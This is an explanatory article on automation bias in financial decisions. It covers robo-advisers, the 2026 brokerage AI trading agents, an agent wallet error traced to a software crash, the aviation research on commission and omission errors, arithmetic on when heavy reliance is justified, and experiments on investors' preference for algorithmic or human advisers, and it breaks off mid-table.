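# Automation bias in financial decisions: over-trust in algorithms, blame after losses, and human oversight

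## Which financial decisions are automated, and how they lose money

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, so that a person follows the system's errors or fails to notice them. In personal finance, it concerns people who let software advise them on investments or invest for them. Both are forms of delegation, which means letting another person or a system make a decision whose results fall on oneself. During 2026, several American brokerages went further and let AI systems place orders in customers' accounts from instructions in ordinary English. Whether an investor trusts such a system too much, and who deserves the blame when it loses money, depends on what the investor delegated and what went wrong.

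### The systems

A robo-adviser is an automated service that builds an investment portfolio for a client and usually maintains it afterwards. Betterment and Wealthfront are well-known examples. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The client first answers questions about goals, investment horizon and risk tolerance. The service then builds a portfolio, typically with modern portfolio theory, a method for finding the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. After that the software rebalances, restoring the chosen proportions when price movements have shifted them, and it may sell losing positions to cut the client's tax bill. Many of these services charge a percentage of the money they manage instead of a commission on each product. They manage the portfolio and leave most retirement and estate planning to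 others.

Funds run by quantitative models invest pooled money using rules that researchers derive from data. The software searches for price signals and can trade on them within milliseconds. Investors leave every trade to the fund and rarely learn the rules, but the fund's staff oversee the model's trading. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026), financial firms already used large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) to read news and draft memos, but mostly kept a person involved when real money was at stake.

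Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude give investment advice only when asked. In Mint's *Is AI good at stock-market timing?*, David Allison, an adviser in North Carolina, says that more and more of his clients ask AI for such advice and that its answers to simple, general questions are often accurate. A robo-adviser's clients all answer the same questions, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on what the user thought to mention. Many human advisers are fiduciaries, with a legal duty to put the client's interests first, and someone who relies on a chatbot has no such adviser to turn to afterwards.

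A trading agent is an AI system that can place orders in an investor's account from plain-language instructions. Often it is the same model that powers a chatbot, connected to a brokerage account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI models use outside services. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested these connections with funded accounts and found that seven of 14 brokers ran their own MCP servers, all launched in 2026. An instruction can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock. It can also be a standing order, and Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives the example of a Robinhood agent told to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

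### Degrees of delegation

You can judge how much an investor has delegated by what happens if the investor does nothing. If the system only gives advice, nothing happens. This is true of a chatbot's suggestions and of the standard AI connection at Interactive Brokers, where the agent drafts an order and the client has to submit it from the broker's own platform.

Some systems carry out advice by default, so the investor agrees to a plan once and the system keeps executing it until the investor steps in. Robo-advisers work this way, and so do the agents of the brokerage Public. Inskip notes that Public's customers approve a strategy and then get no alert before each transaction.

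When the system has full control, it also chooses what to buy and sell. A Robinhood customer can turn off trade approvals, tell an agent to rebalance toward the strongest opportunities in a sector, and learn of each purchase from a notification. Interactive Brokers added a similar option, Autonomous Trading, on 21 October 2026.

A single setting can move an investor from one end of this range to the other. Inskip found that Robinhood's approval setting, which has the agent propose trades and the customer place them, was on by default for the company's built-in agents. It was off by default for outside agents that customers connect themselves, so those customers mostly watch unless they turn it on.

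The formal degree of automation can also overstate how much the investor decided. SoFi, a financial services company, says its Composer product differs from agentic trading because Composer's AI only helps the customer write fixed rules, which then run as written. But a customer can also pick one of more than 2,000 strategies built by other users and deploy it within seconds, approving all of its rules without necessarily understanding any of them.

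### The parties to a loss

A losing trade can involve four parties. The investor owns the money. A firm executes the orders as a broker or recommends investments as an adviser. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, built the model. A human supervisor may also review what the system does.

A company's role can vary by product. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect their own agents through Coinbase for Agents and acts as the venue for the trades. Its in-app agent, Coinbase Advisor, makes recommendations, and a Coinbase company has registered as an investment adviser for that product with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

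The supervisor's role is the one most likely to go unfilled. At a hedge fund, a portfolio manager is employed to watch the model. In a retail account, the customer usually has to do it. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents, its disclosures made customers responsible for monitoring positions and checking that the agent operates as intended. Yet the company's later announcement also promoted strategies that run overnight while the customer sleeps. The arrangement relies on supervision by customers, many of whom delegate because they do not want to watch the market.

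### The 2026 launches and the first results

Public began rolling out its Agents to selected members on 31 March (Public, 2026). The customer describes a strategy, answers the software's follow-up questions and activates the finished workflow. Robinhood followed on 27 May with Agentic Trading, a trial version that at first covered only shares and required customers to bring their own agent. Coinbase for Agents arrived on 11 June, according to a timeline compiled by Finder, a consumer finance site. It started with cryptocurrencies and their derivatives. SoFi launched Composer on 23 June after buying the start-up behind it. SoFi did not disclose the price, according to Saini's *SoFi deepens AI-powered trading ambitions with Composer deal*. Webull opened an MCP server early in the summer. On 4 August it added direct connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to TBBW Magazine's *Webull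 CEO*.

On 29 September Robinhood announced an agent inside its app, which removed the need for any technical setup. Roberts reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood (2026) described the product as coming soon to eligible American customers, and Inskip found it still rolling out in November. More than 150,000 customers, a little over half a percent of the customer base, had opened accounts for outside agents by late September. The widely repeated figure of almost 30 million a day is the number of times agents used Robinhood's tools, including market data lookups, not the number of trades.

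In press reports, these early users range from enthusiastic to regretful. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, 19-year-old Dean Ahrens describes an options strategy, run by an agent, that took an account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. Colin Edsman, a hairdresser, says a team of Claude agents is beating most of the accounts Edsman runs by hand. Neither reported a major loss. But Ahrens made more than 500% on one trade in two options contracts, and a gain that concentrated is as consistent with luck as with skill.

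The software engineer Jake Nesler gave a more mixed account in the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*. He trained an agent to trade $100,000 of simulated money, and it gained about 7% in 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At times it fell as much as 22% from its earlier value, and 30 days with swings that large cannot show whether the agent has any skill. The risk came partly from Nesler, who repeatedly pushed the agent toward bolder trades, though it favoured large, stable companies when left alone. With about $30 of real money on the prediction market Kalshi, the agent won some 60% of its bets on Bitcoin prices but eventually lost all the money. The article also traces a viral claim of a 5,860% return in two days, which another account showed was impossible.

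Contests between models avoid the bias that arises because people who made money are more eager to talk about it. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology stocks for two weeks in four competitions, starting each one with $10,000 apiece. Bloomberg reported that the models together lost about a third of the capital and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. Two weeks is a short trial, and some of the models that Robinhood now offers are newer than those in the contests.

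The fair comparison for a retail agent is often its owner, though. Most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or lag the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), so an agent can lose money and still do no worse than its owner would have.

### Four causes of loss

**Bad luck on a sound decision.** Suppose that a portfolio's yearly return follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 12%. The portfolio loses money when the return falls below zero, and zero lies 6 points, or half a standard deviation, below the average:

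P(return < 0) = Φ((0 − 6) / 12) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The portfolio therefore loses money in about 31% of years, even though nobody has made a mistake. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one losing year in any five is 84%. Over ten years, the standard deviation of the average yearly return shrinks to 12/√10, or about 3.8%, and the chance of a negative average drops to about 6%. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than the bell curve implies, so these figures, if anything, understate the risk. An investor who dismisses a robo-adviser after one bad year may be showing outcome bias, judging a decision by its result rather than by what anyone could have known at the time.

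**Bad advice.** Advice is bad if it was wrong for the client, or wrong about the market, on the information available at the time, even if it makes money. According to Hindustan Times, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that AI models asked for a general investment strategy recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued, much-publicised companies, with no apparent gain over passive benchmarks. Mihai Cucuringu, a mathematician at UCLA, and colleagues tested strategies based on language models on 20 years of market data, including the 2008 crisis and the Covid-19 crash. They included companies that had since left the stock exchange, because leaving them out makes any strategy look better than it is. Mint reports that most of the strategies failed to beat buying and holding because they were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.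 Larger models did not reliably outperform smaller ones.

Advice that is reasonable for one investor can also cause losses when too many systems give it. In the "quant meltdown" of 2007, a number of quantitative funds rushed to sell at the same time and took deep losses. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader, warns in the same Hindustan Times article that retail agents drawing on the same public data could crowd together similarly.

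**Faulty execution.** In these cases, the system fails to carry out its strategy. The best-known example is Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. On 22 February 2026, it gave a large sum, at least on paper, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's maker, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who blogs as pashpashpash, traced the error to a software crash.

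Pash had given the agent $50,000, and strangers then created a token in its name and assigned its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then a tool name longer than 200 characters made its session impossible to load. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It resumed the routine, but without accounting for the some 52 million tokens already in its wallet. At the next request, the agent bought about $300 worth, checked the balance only after the purchase, treated the whole balance as what it had just bought, and sent everything.

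In Pash's account, the agent had the intended amount right but lacked a record of its own holdings. This does not support Finder's description of the case as an autonomous system misreading a plain-language instruction. A balance check before the purchase would have helped, but better investment judgement would not have.

The size of the loss is less certain than the headlines suggest. Pash put it at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at about $441,000 but reported that the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were so few buyers. Pash had not paid for most of the tokens. Pash was the investor, the agent's builder and its only supervisor, so blame is unusually simple to assign.

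**Misconduct by the firm.** Automation removes the salesperson on commission but leaves the company's incentives in place. Feng and colleagues list several ways these incentives can bias automated advice. A robo-adviser may favour funds that its parent company issues and earns fees on. A platform may earn money by sending customers' orders to particular venues, or design its questionnaire to sell premium services. Trading venues also gain when agents trade often, because their revenue depends on volume. A conflict of interest becomes misconduct when the firm conceals it or lets it work against the client.

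This cause is the hardest to recognise from the outside. Human brokers have sometimes traded a client's account excessively to earn commissions, known as churning, and an agent that overtrades through poor judgement produces a similar account statement. Hidden costs are even harder to detect. Feng and colleagues cite evidence from Canada that portfolios run with human advisers cost clients about 1.5 percentage points a year more than comparable funds. If a firm steered the client in the example above into products with that much extra cost, the expected return would fall from 6% to 4.5%, and the chance of a losing year would rise from 31% to 35%, which is four or five more losing years in a century and too few for a client to notice.

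## What automation bias is, and how it differs from justified reliance

A client who pays hidden costs for years because the app's portfolio looked fine has relied on the software and lost money as a result. Whether this was automation bias depends on what the client could have checked and whether checking would have helped. Psychologists developed the concept in research on aircraft cockpits, where both questions are much easier to answer than they are for a brokerage account.

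### Origins in aviation

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people behave when an automated aid is usually right. Airlines had automated much of flying to reduce human error, and the two suspected that the automation was also creating new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

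Investors can make both commission and omission errors. Suppose a client saving for a house next spring mistypes the date in a robo-adviser's questionnaire, and the software proposes a portfolio of 90% shares. The client makes a commission error by approving the plan even though the confirmation screen shows a horizon of 20 years. Now suppose an investor has asked a trading agent to send an alert whenever news threatens a holding. One of the companies loses its auditor and every financial newspaper reports it, but the agent's news feed does not carry the story. The investor reads the story but makes an omission error by doing nothing because no alert has come.

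The first study in Skitka's report compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had the aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

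Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students with the aid missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the instruments. Only one aided student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68 for the other group. Its score nearly matched the aid's own reliability of 88%. The students also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation among about 40 students doesn't show which came first.

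More recent work has found the same tendency with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, though it is difficult to determine how much reliance is too much.

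### Complacency, trust, appreciation and ignorance

Complacency is a failure to monitor. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. An investor who never opens the app during a busy month at work is complacent. An investor who opens it, reads a warning that contradicts the recommendation and follows the recommendation anyway shows automation bias without complacency. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single attention-based model to explain both.

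Automation bias and justified reliance are often hard to tell apart in practice. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, argued that terms like "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make mistakes with such aids, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all the causes. In finance, an app that shows returns on the front page and fees three menus down will mislead sceptical customers as well as trusting ones.

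Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Skitka's students, for example, underrated the aid yet followed its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice.

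Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed everyone the same advice of 163 pounds and let them revise. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so relying more on the algorithm made their guesses more accurate, though it would have made them less accurate if the advice had been bad. Experiments on whether investors prefer human or automated advisers have given mixed results.

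Ignorance can also look like automation bias. Someone who does not know why it is risky to hold only five technology stocks may accept that portfolio from a chatbot, but would also accept it from a friend or a magazine. To tell ignorance from automation bias, a researcher has to know what the person would have done without the advice. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide alone first, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation.

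### Two error rates

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that a person rejects. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse.

Researchers measure over-reliance using different sets of cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Suppose an investor receives ten wrong recommendations, had already made the same mistake in four cases, and switches to the AI's answer in three of the other six. The over-reliance rate is 70% across all ten cases but 50% across the six disagreements. The 50% figure measures the system's influence more cleanly, while the 70% figure also includes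 errors the investor would have made alone. Comparing rates from different experiments therefore requires knowing which cases each rate includes.

Either rate can mislead on its own. An investor who accepts every recommendation has an over-reliance rate of 100%, which sounds alarming, and an under-reliance rate of zero.

### When heavy reliance is justified

Suppose that every decision has a yes or no answer, such as whether to buy a certain fund, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *h* the share of right recommendations that the investor accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that the investor accepts. In the terms above, *f* is the over-reliance rate and 1 − *h* is the under-reliance rate. The share of decisions that turn out right is then

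a·h + (1 − a)(1 − f)

The first term counts good advice that the investor followed, and the second counts bad advice that the investor rejected. With a system that is right 70% of the time, an investor who accepts everything decides correctly in 70% of cases. A discerning investor accepts 90% of the right recommendations and only half of the wrong ones:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78

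A third investor knows that the system is wrong 30% of the time and therefore rejects 30% of its recommendations, but has no idea which ones are wrong:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

This investor's caution lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, because each random rejection is more likely to throw away good advice than bad. Matching the number of rejections to the number of errors is a habit psychologists call "probability matching." *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al., 2023), an earlier version of Schoeffer and colleagues' paper, likewise notes that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong raise their expected accuracy by "blindly" accepting more of it.

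This is a problem for one common measure of over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, lists several signs of excessive reliance, including accepting recommendations more often than the system is right. By that standard, the investor who accepts everything relies too much, since 100% is more than 70%, and the random rejecter relies the right amount, despite making far more mistakes. How often people accept advice reveals little unless we also know which advice they accepted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from a third to 100%.

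The formula also shows how good a checker has to be. Checking beats accepting everything only if the bad advice it catches outweighs the good advice it throws away:

(1 − a)(1 − f) > a(1 − h)

If a system is 70% accurate, an investor who checks its recommendations does better than one who never checks only if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. The discerning investor rejects 50% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, a ratio of five. If the system is 90% accurate, the required ratio rises to nine, and the same investor does worse than someone who never checks.

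| Investor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions, 70% accurate system | Correct decisions, 90% accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Discerning | 90% | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| Rejects 30% at random | 70% | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Scepticism helps only investors who can tell good advice from bad, and they have to be better at this as the system improves.

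The table counts all mistakes equally, but in investing they rarely cost the same. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, perhaps because the wrong ones are large bets on a single stock. With the 90% accurate system, accepting everything then costs an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 units per decision. The discerning investor loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 units by following bad advice and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 by rejecting good advice, a total of 0.34, and so now comes out ahead. An investor who can check only a few recommendations should therefore check the ones that could lose the most money.

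Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how far people's payoffs fall short of what a rational person could have earned from the same information. They divide this shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions. This division explains why earlier research found signs of both too little and too much reliance. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong AI advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on it too much. Someone who is poor at telling right advice from wrong can reject too much of the first and accept too much of the second.

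Guo and colleagues hold that a rational person should do at least as well as the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following their own judgement. An investor who would be right 55% of the time alone, using a system that is right 70% of the time, should follow the system unless there is specific evidence against a recommendation.

This suggests that heavy reliance is automation bias when an investor had, or could easily have obtained, information that would have led to a better decision on average, but relied on the recommendation instead of looking. Skitka's students showed automation bias in this sense, because accurate gauges were on the same screen as the wrong instructions. This is true even though the aid improved their overall score.

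The same standard applies to people who rely too little. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) offered participants a choice between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. Success paid €4, so choosing the expert lowered the expected payment by 40 cents. They call a choice algorithm aversion only if the person knows that the algorithm is better. The test for automation bias should be at least as strict.

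### Three hard cases

Suppose a novice puts money every month into a cheap index portfolio, which tracks the whole market, and never reads any of the documents. This is a good policy by the formula. The novice cannot tell good investment advice from bad, so rejecting some recommendations would only add mistakes. Raees and Papangelis would partly disagree. They argue that accepting every recommendation from an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. This is right about the novice's skill, but it is not a reason for the novice to behave differently.

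Their objection matters more when the system can change. A broad index fund follows a simple published rule, and the reasons for holding it will probably be about the same in ten years. A trading agent may run on a new model next month, and a novice who never looks will not notice if its advice gets worse. The novice also needs to check a few things at the start, such as the fee and whether the questionnaire recorded the right goal and date. Skipping those checks is automation bias if the only reason is that the app seemed to have taken care of them.

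Staying with a robo-adviser after a losing year can be reasonable. The example portfolio in the previous section lost money in 31% of years when it was sound and in 35% when it carried hidden extra costs of 1.5 percentage points. If a customer thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, a losing year raises the probability of hidden costs from 50% to about 53%, which is no reason to leave. But a customer may also stay for reasons unrelated to trust in the software. Investors tend to sell assets that have gained more readily than assets that have lost (the disposition effect), so someone who cannot bear to sell at a loss may stay while believing the software is useless.

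The judgement changes if the customer has seen something more specific than a loss, such as an account statement showing the same order placed twice, or shares bought in the wrong company because its name was similar. Such evidence does not depend on luck, and a customer who sees it but carries on as before, assuming there was a good reason for it, is making a commission error.

The hardest of the three cases is the professional who signs off a model's trades without reading them. If the model is 90% accurate and the professional is only as discerning as the investor in the table, reading the trades would lower the share of correct decisions from 90% to 86%. But that share doesn't reflect the size of errors, and large trading errors can cost far more than missed gains. The professional also has information that the novice lacks, such as the client's circumstances and the firm's limits on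 risk. Above all, clients and colleagues take the signature to mean that somebody has checked the trades. Signing without reading them is automation bias even when every trade turns out well. A reviewer who believes that reviewing adds nothing should tell the firm, so that it stops relying on the review.

Professionals can also rely too little on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. Researchers have studied professionals less than the public, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited lay people.

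### Why markets hide the quality of advice

The formula uses *a*, *h* and *f*, and measuring each one requires knowing which recommendations were right. In the flight simulator, the gauges showed this immediately. In markets, even sound advice can lose money, so it takes many results to judge whether the recommendations were right.

Suppose a system predicts whether the market will rise or fall next month and is right 55% of the time, which would be a valuable skill. A coin would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points over *n* predictions. The system's five-point advantage equals two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after 400 predictions, which would take 33 years at one a month. A system that was right 70% of the time would reach the same threshold after 25 predictions, or about two years, but an investor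 is unlikely to find one.

A similar calculation works for returns. If bad advice costs a client *d* percentage points a year and yearly returns have a standard deviation of *s*, the cost equals two standard deviations of the average over *T* years when

T = (2s / d)²

For the example portfolio, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a hidden cost of 1.5, it would take 256 years of returns to detect the cost. Comparing the portfolio with a cheap fund that holds similar assets greatly shortens this time, because most of the ups and downs are common to both. If the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 3 points, detection takes 16 years. Many people would not wait that long, and a client who looks up the fees can find the same problem in a few minutes.

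Trading agents produce results much faster, since an agent may place hundreds of orders in a week. But trades in similar stocks over the same few days tend to win or lose together, so a hundred of them may contain little more information than a handful of independent trades. Developers also release new models every few months, so by the time an agent has built up a meaningful record, the model that produced it may no longer be in use.

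Because returns are noisy, some kinds of financial advice are much easier to judge than others. An investor can check immediately whether a portfolio is diversified, what it costs, whether it suits the date when the money is needed, and whether the system placed the order as instructed. The investor can't immediately check a forecast that a share will beat the market. Researchers who measure over-reliance on financial advice usually avoid this problem by putting errors in the advice themselves, so they know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

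## Do investors prefer algorithms to human advisers?

In some experiments, investors prefer algorithms to human advisers, and in others they prefer the human or have no clear preference. Claims of widespread automation bias in finance often start from the idea that people prefer the algorithm. The experimental results depend largely on what alternative the researchers offered. When investors could compare fees or returns, they cared more about these than about whether the adviser was human.

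The dispute over whether people prefer algorithms began outside finance. *Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) describes experiments in which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them rely on an algorithm or on themselves. Most people who had not seen the algorithm's earlier forecasts chose the algorithm. Those who had seen them were less likely to choose it, even when it had forecast better than they had. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in a weight-guessing experiment, but their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Investors regularly see apparent mistakes, because even a sound portfolio often loses money.

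### Evidence of a preference

Packin surveyed 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each respondent imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings in the stock market on the recommendation of a reputable adviser, which was a stockbroker for half of them and an "online automated investment advisor" for the other half. They rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that they had received the best possible recommendation. Respondents with the automated adviser were more confident, whichever amount they had imagined investing. Age, gender, race, social class, education and political views made no significant difference.

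Packin then told respondents that the investment had fallen by 30% and asked how likely they were to use the same service again. Those with the automated adviser were still more willing. If the type of adviser made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 700 such surveys.

The preference therefore persisted after a bad result. The survey cannot show whether the loss damaged trust in one adviser more than in the other, because the first question measured confidence and the follow-up measured willingness to return. Each respondent rated only one adviser, so nobody chose between them. Nobody saw an actual recommendation or risked money. Packin acknowledges that people who earn money through online tasks may trust algorithms more than the public does.

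Because the human expert was a stockbroker, respondents may also have been expressing distrust of brokers more than a preference for software. Packin cites polls in which nurses and doctors are among the most trusted professionals, while bankers and business executives rank much lower.

### Evidence of indifference

A laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim compared human and algorithmic fund managers more directly. In each session, the student with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became a fund manager and competed with an algorithm. The other students, 102 in all, chose which of the two would invest for them in each of ten rounds. They earned what their chosen manager made in one randomly drawn round, minus a fee.

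Each round consisted of six investments, and in each one the manager chose between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid either €5 or €1. A good stock paid €5 with a probability of 70%, for an average of €3.80, and a bad one paid €5 with a probability of 30%, for an average of €2.20. Nobody knew at the start of a round whether the stock was good or bad. The algorithm updated the probabilities after each payoff and bought whichever asset had the higher expected return. Since even a good stock paid only €1 three times in ten, the algorithm often made sound choices that turned out badly, as real investment managers do.

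With equal fees, 56% of students chose the algorithm in the first round, but the group was too small for this to show a preference. The share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth rounds and reached 63% in the last two. Over the experiment, the algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more per round than the human managers.

Students chose between the algorithm and the human manager mostly on past returns. Each extra euro the algorithm had earned raised the probability of choosing it by about 3%, and each extra euro the human manager had earned lowered it by a similar amount. Students reacted somewhat more strongly when the algorithm underperformed, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 100 investors, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest extra penalty for an algorithm's errors. Students also showed outcome bias, rewarding both managers for lucky payoffs and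 largely ignoring whether their decisions had been sensible.

Fees mattered even more. At the outset, only 13% of students chose the human manager when the human cost €1 more per round than the algorithm, and only 15% chose the algorithm when it cost €1 more. The algorithm made about €19 in a typical round, so few students were willing to give up about 5% of their payoff for the manager they preferred. The result doesn't rule out weaker preferences, which would matter outside the laboratory because an extra 1% a year in fees is a lot for a long-term investor.

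Two other studies found little difference. In *Do investors rely on robots?* (2020), Alemanni, Angelovski and colleagues had about 180 students in Rome choose one of six portfolios and answer a questionnaire about risk. The students then received a recommendation from a human adviser or a computer platform and chose again. The type of adviser did not affect how likely they were to follow the advice. They were more likely to follow it when it matched their first choice, but that does not show that the adviser influenced them. When the recommendation differed from their first choice, students seemed more inclined to follow the human. The researchers barred the human advisers from explaining the options, which removed one of the main reasons to consult a person.

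*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports no difference in trust or investment between a human adviser and a robo-adviser named FinBot, except that participants rated the human slightly more dependable. It also describes an earlier finding by Hodge and colleagues that people making complex decisions prefer a human adviser with a name but a robo-adviser without one. These preferences are probably not very firm if a name can change them.

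### Evidence of aversion

*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five experiments on companies in morally controversial industries, often called "sin stocks". The 3,828 participants were recruited on Mechanical Turk, as Packin's were. In three of the experiments, participants judged whether a fund manager or a computer algorithm should be free to exclude certain companies from a portfolio or, in one case, to invest more heavily in them. They found this more acceptable for a human in all three, by 0.31, 0.62 and 0.90 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A warning that excluding companies might lower returns made no difference.

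These answers concern who should have the authority to make judgements that are often moral, and someone could deny a computer that authority but still let it pick an index fund. The other two experiments tested something closer to a choice of adviser. Participants saw the past prices of several stocks and chose whether a group of knowledgeable people or a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, should predict the future prices. When participants earned a bonus for picking the more accurate adviser, 52% picked the neural network. When the researchers told participants that the two had performed about equally well overall, 57.3% picked the humans.

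In these two experiments combined, 47% of participants preferred the algorithm. Niszczota and Kaszás report an average aversion to algorithms of 0.39 standard deviations across all five experiments and call it considerable, but most of it comes from the three experiments about authority.

Filiz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, asked 160 German students to build four portfolios and let them delegate each one to a robo-adviser that always made the best possible choice. In the simplest task, students picked two shares from companies Y and Z. Each company paid a dividend of 8 or nothing per share with equal probability, independently of the other company. Students were paid the portfolio's dividend divided by its variance, which rewarded low risk. Two shares in the same company have an expected dividend of 8 and a variance of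 64, while one share in each has the same expected dividend and a variance of 32. Mixing therefore doubles the expected payment, from 8/64 to 8/32, whatever the companies paid in earlier years.

The students knew that the robo-adviser used all the information in the best way, but they delegated only 258 of 640 decisions (40%) to it. Those who never delegated had an expected payment of €6.36, over a fifth less than the €8.13 for those who always did.

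Half of the students decided for another participant, who could later ask them to justify their choices. When they built portfolios themselves, these students found the best one 41% of the time, compared with 30% for students deciding on their own behalf. But they delegated as rarely as the others. The experiment shows that many people like to keep control of a decision or overrate their own judgement. It did not offer a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would prefer one.

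### Robo-advice compared with no advice

Human advisers are too expensive for many small investors, whose realistic alternative to a robo-adviser is deciding alone. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, studied this choice in a ten-week experiment. They invited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group invested alone, another received weekly advice from an algorithm, and the third had an algorithm that carried out its own advice unless the investor overrode it. The researchers tailored the advice to each person's risk tolerance, which they estimated from a choice among five lotteries. Everyone who joined started with £50 of experimental money, and 100 randomly chosen participants received the final value of their portfolios.

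About 80% of people signed up in every group, so the prospect of a robo-adviser neither attracted them nor put them off. However, it greatly affected what they did next.

| Outcome | No robo-adviser | Advice only | Automatic implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
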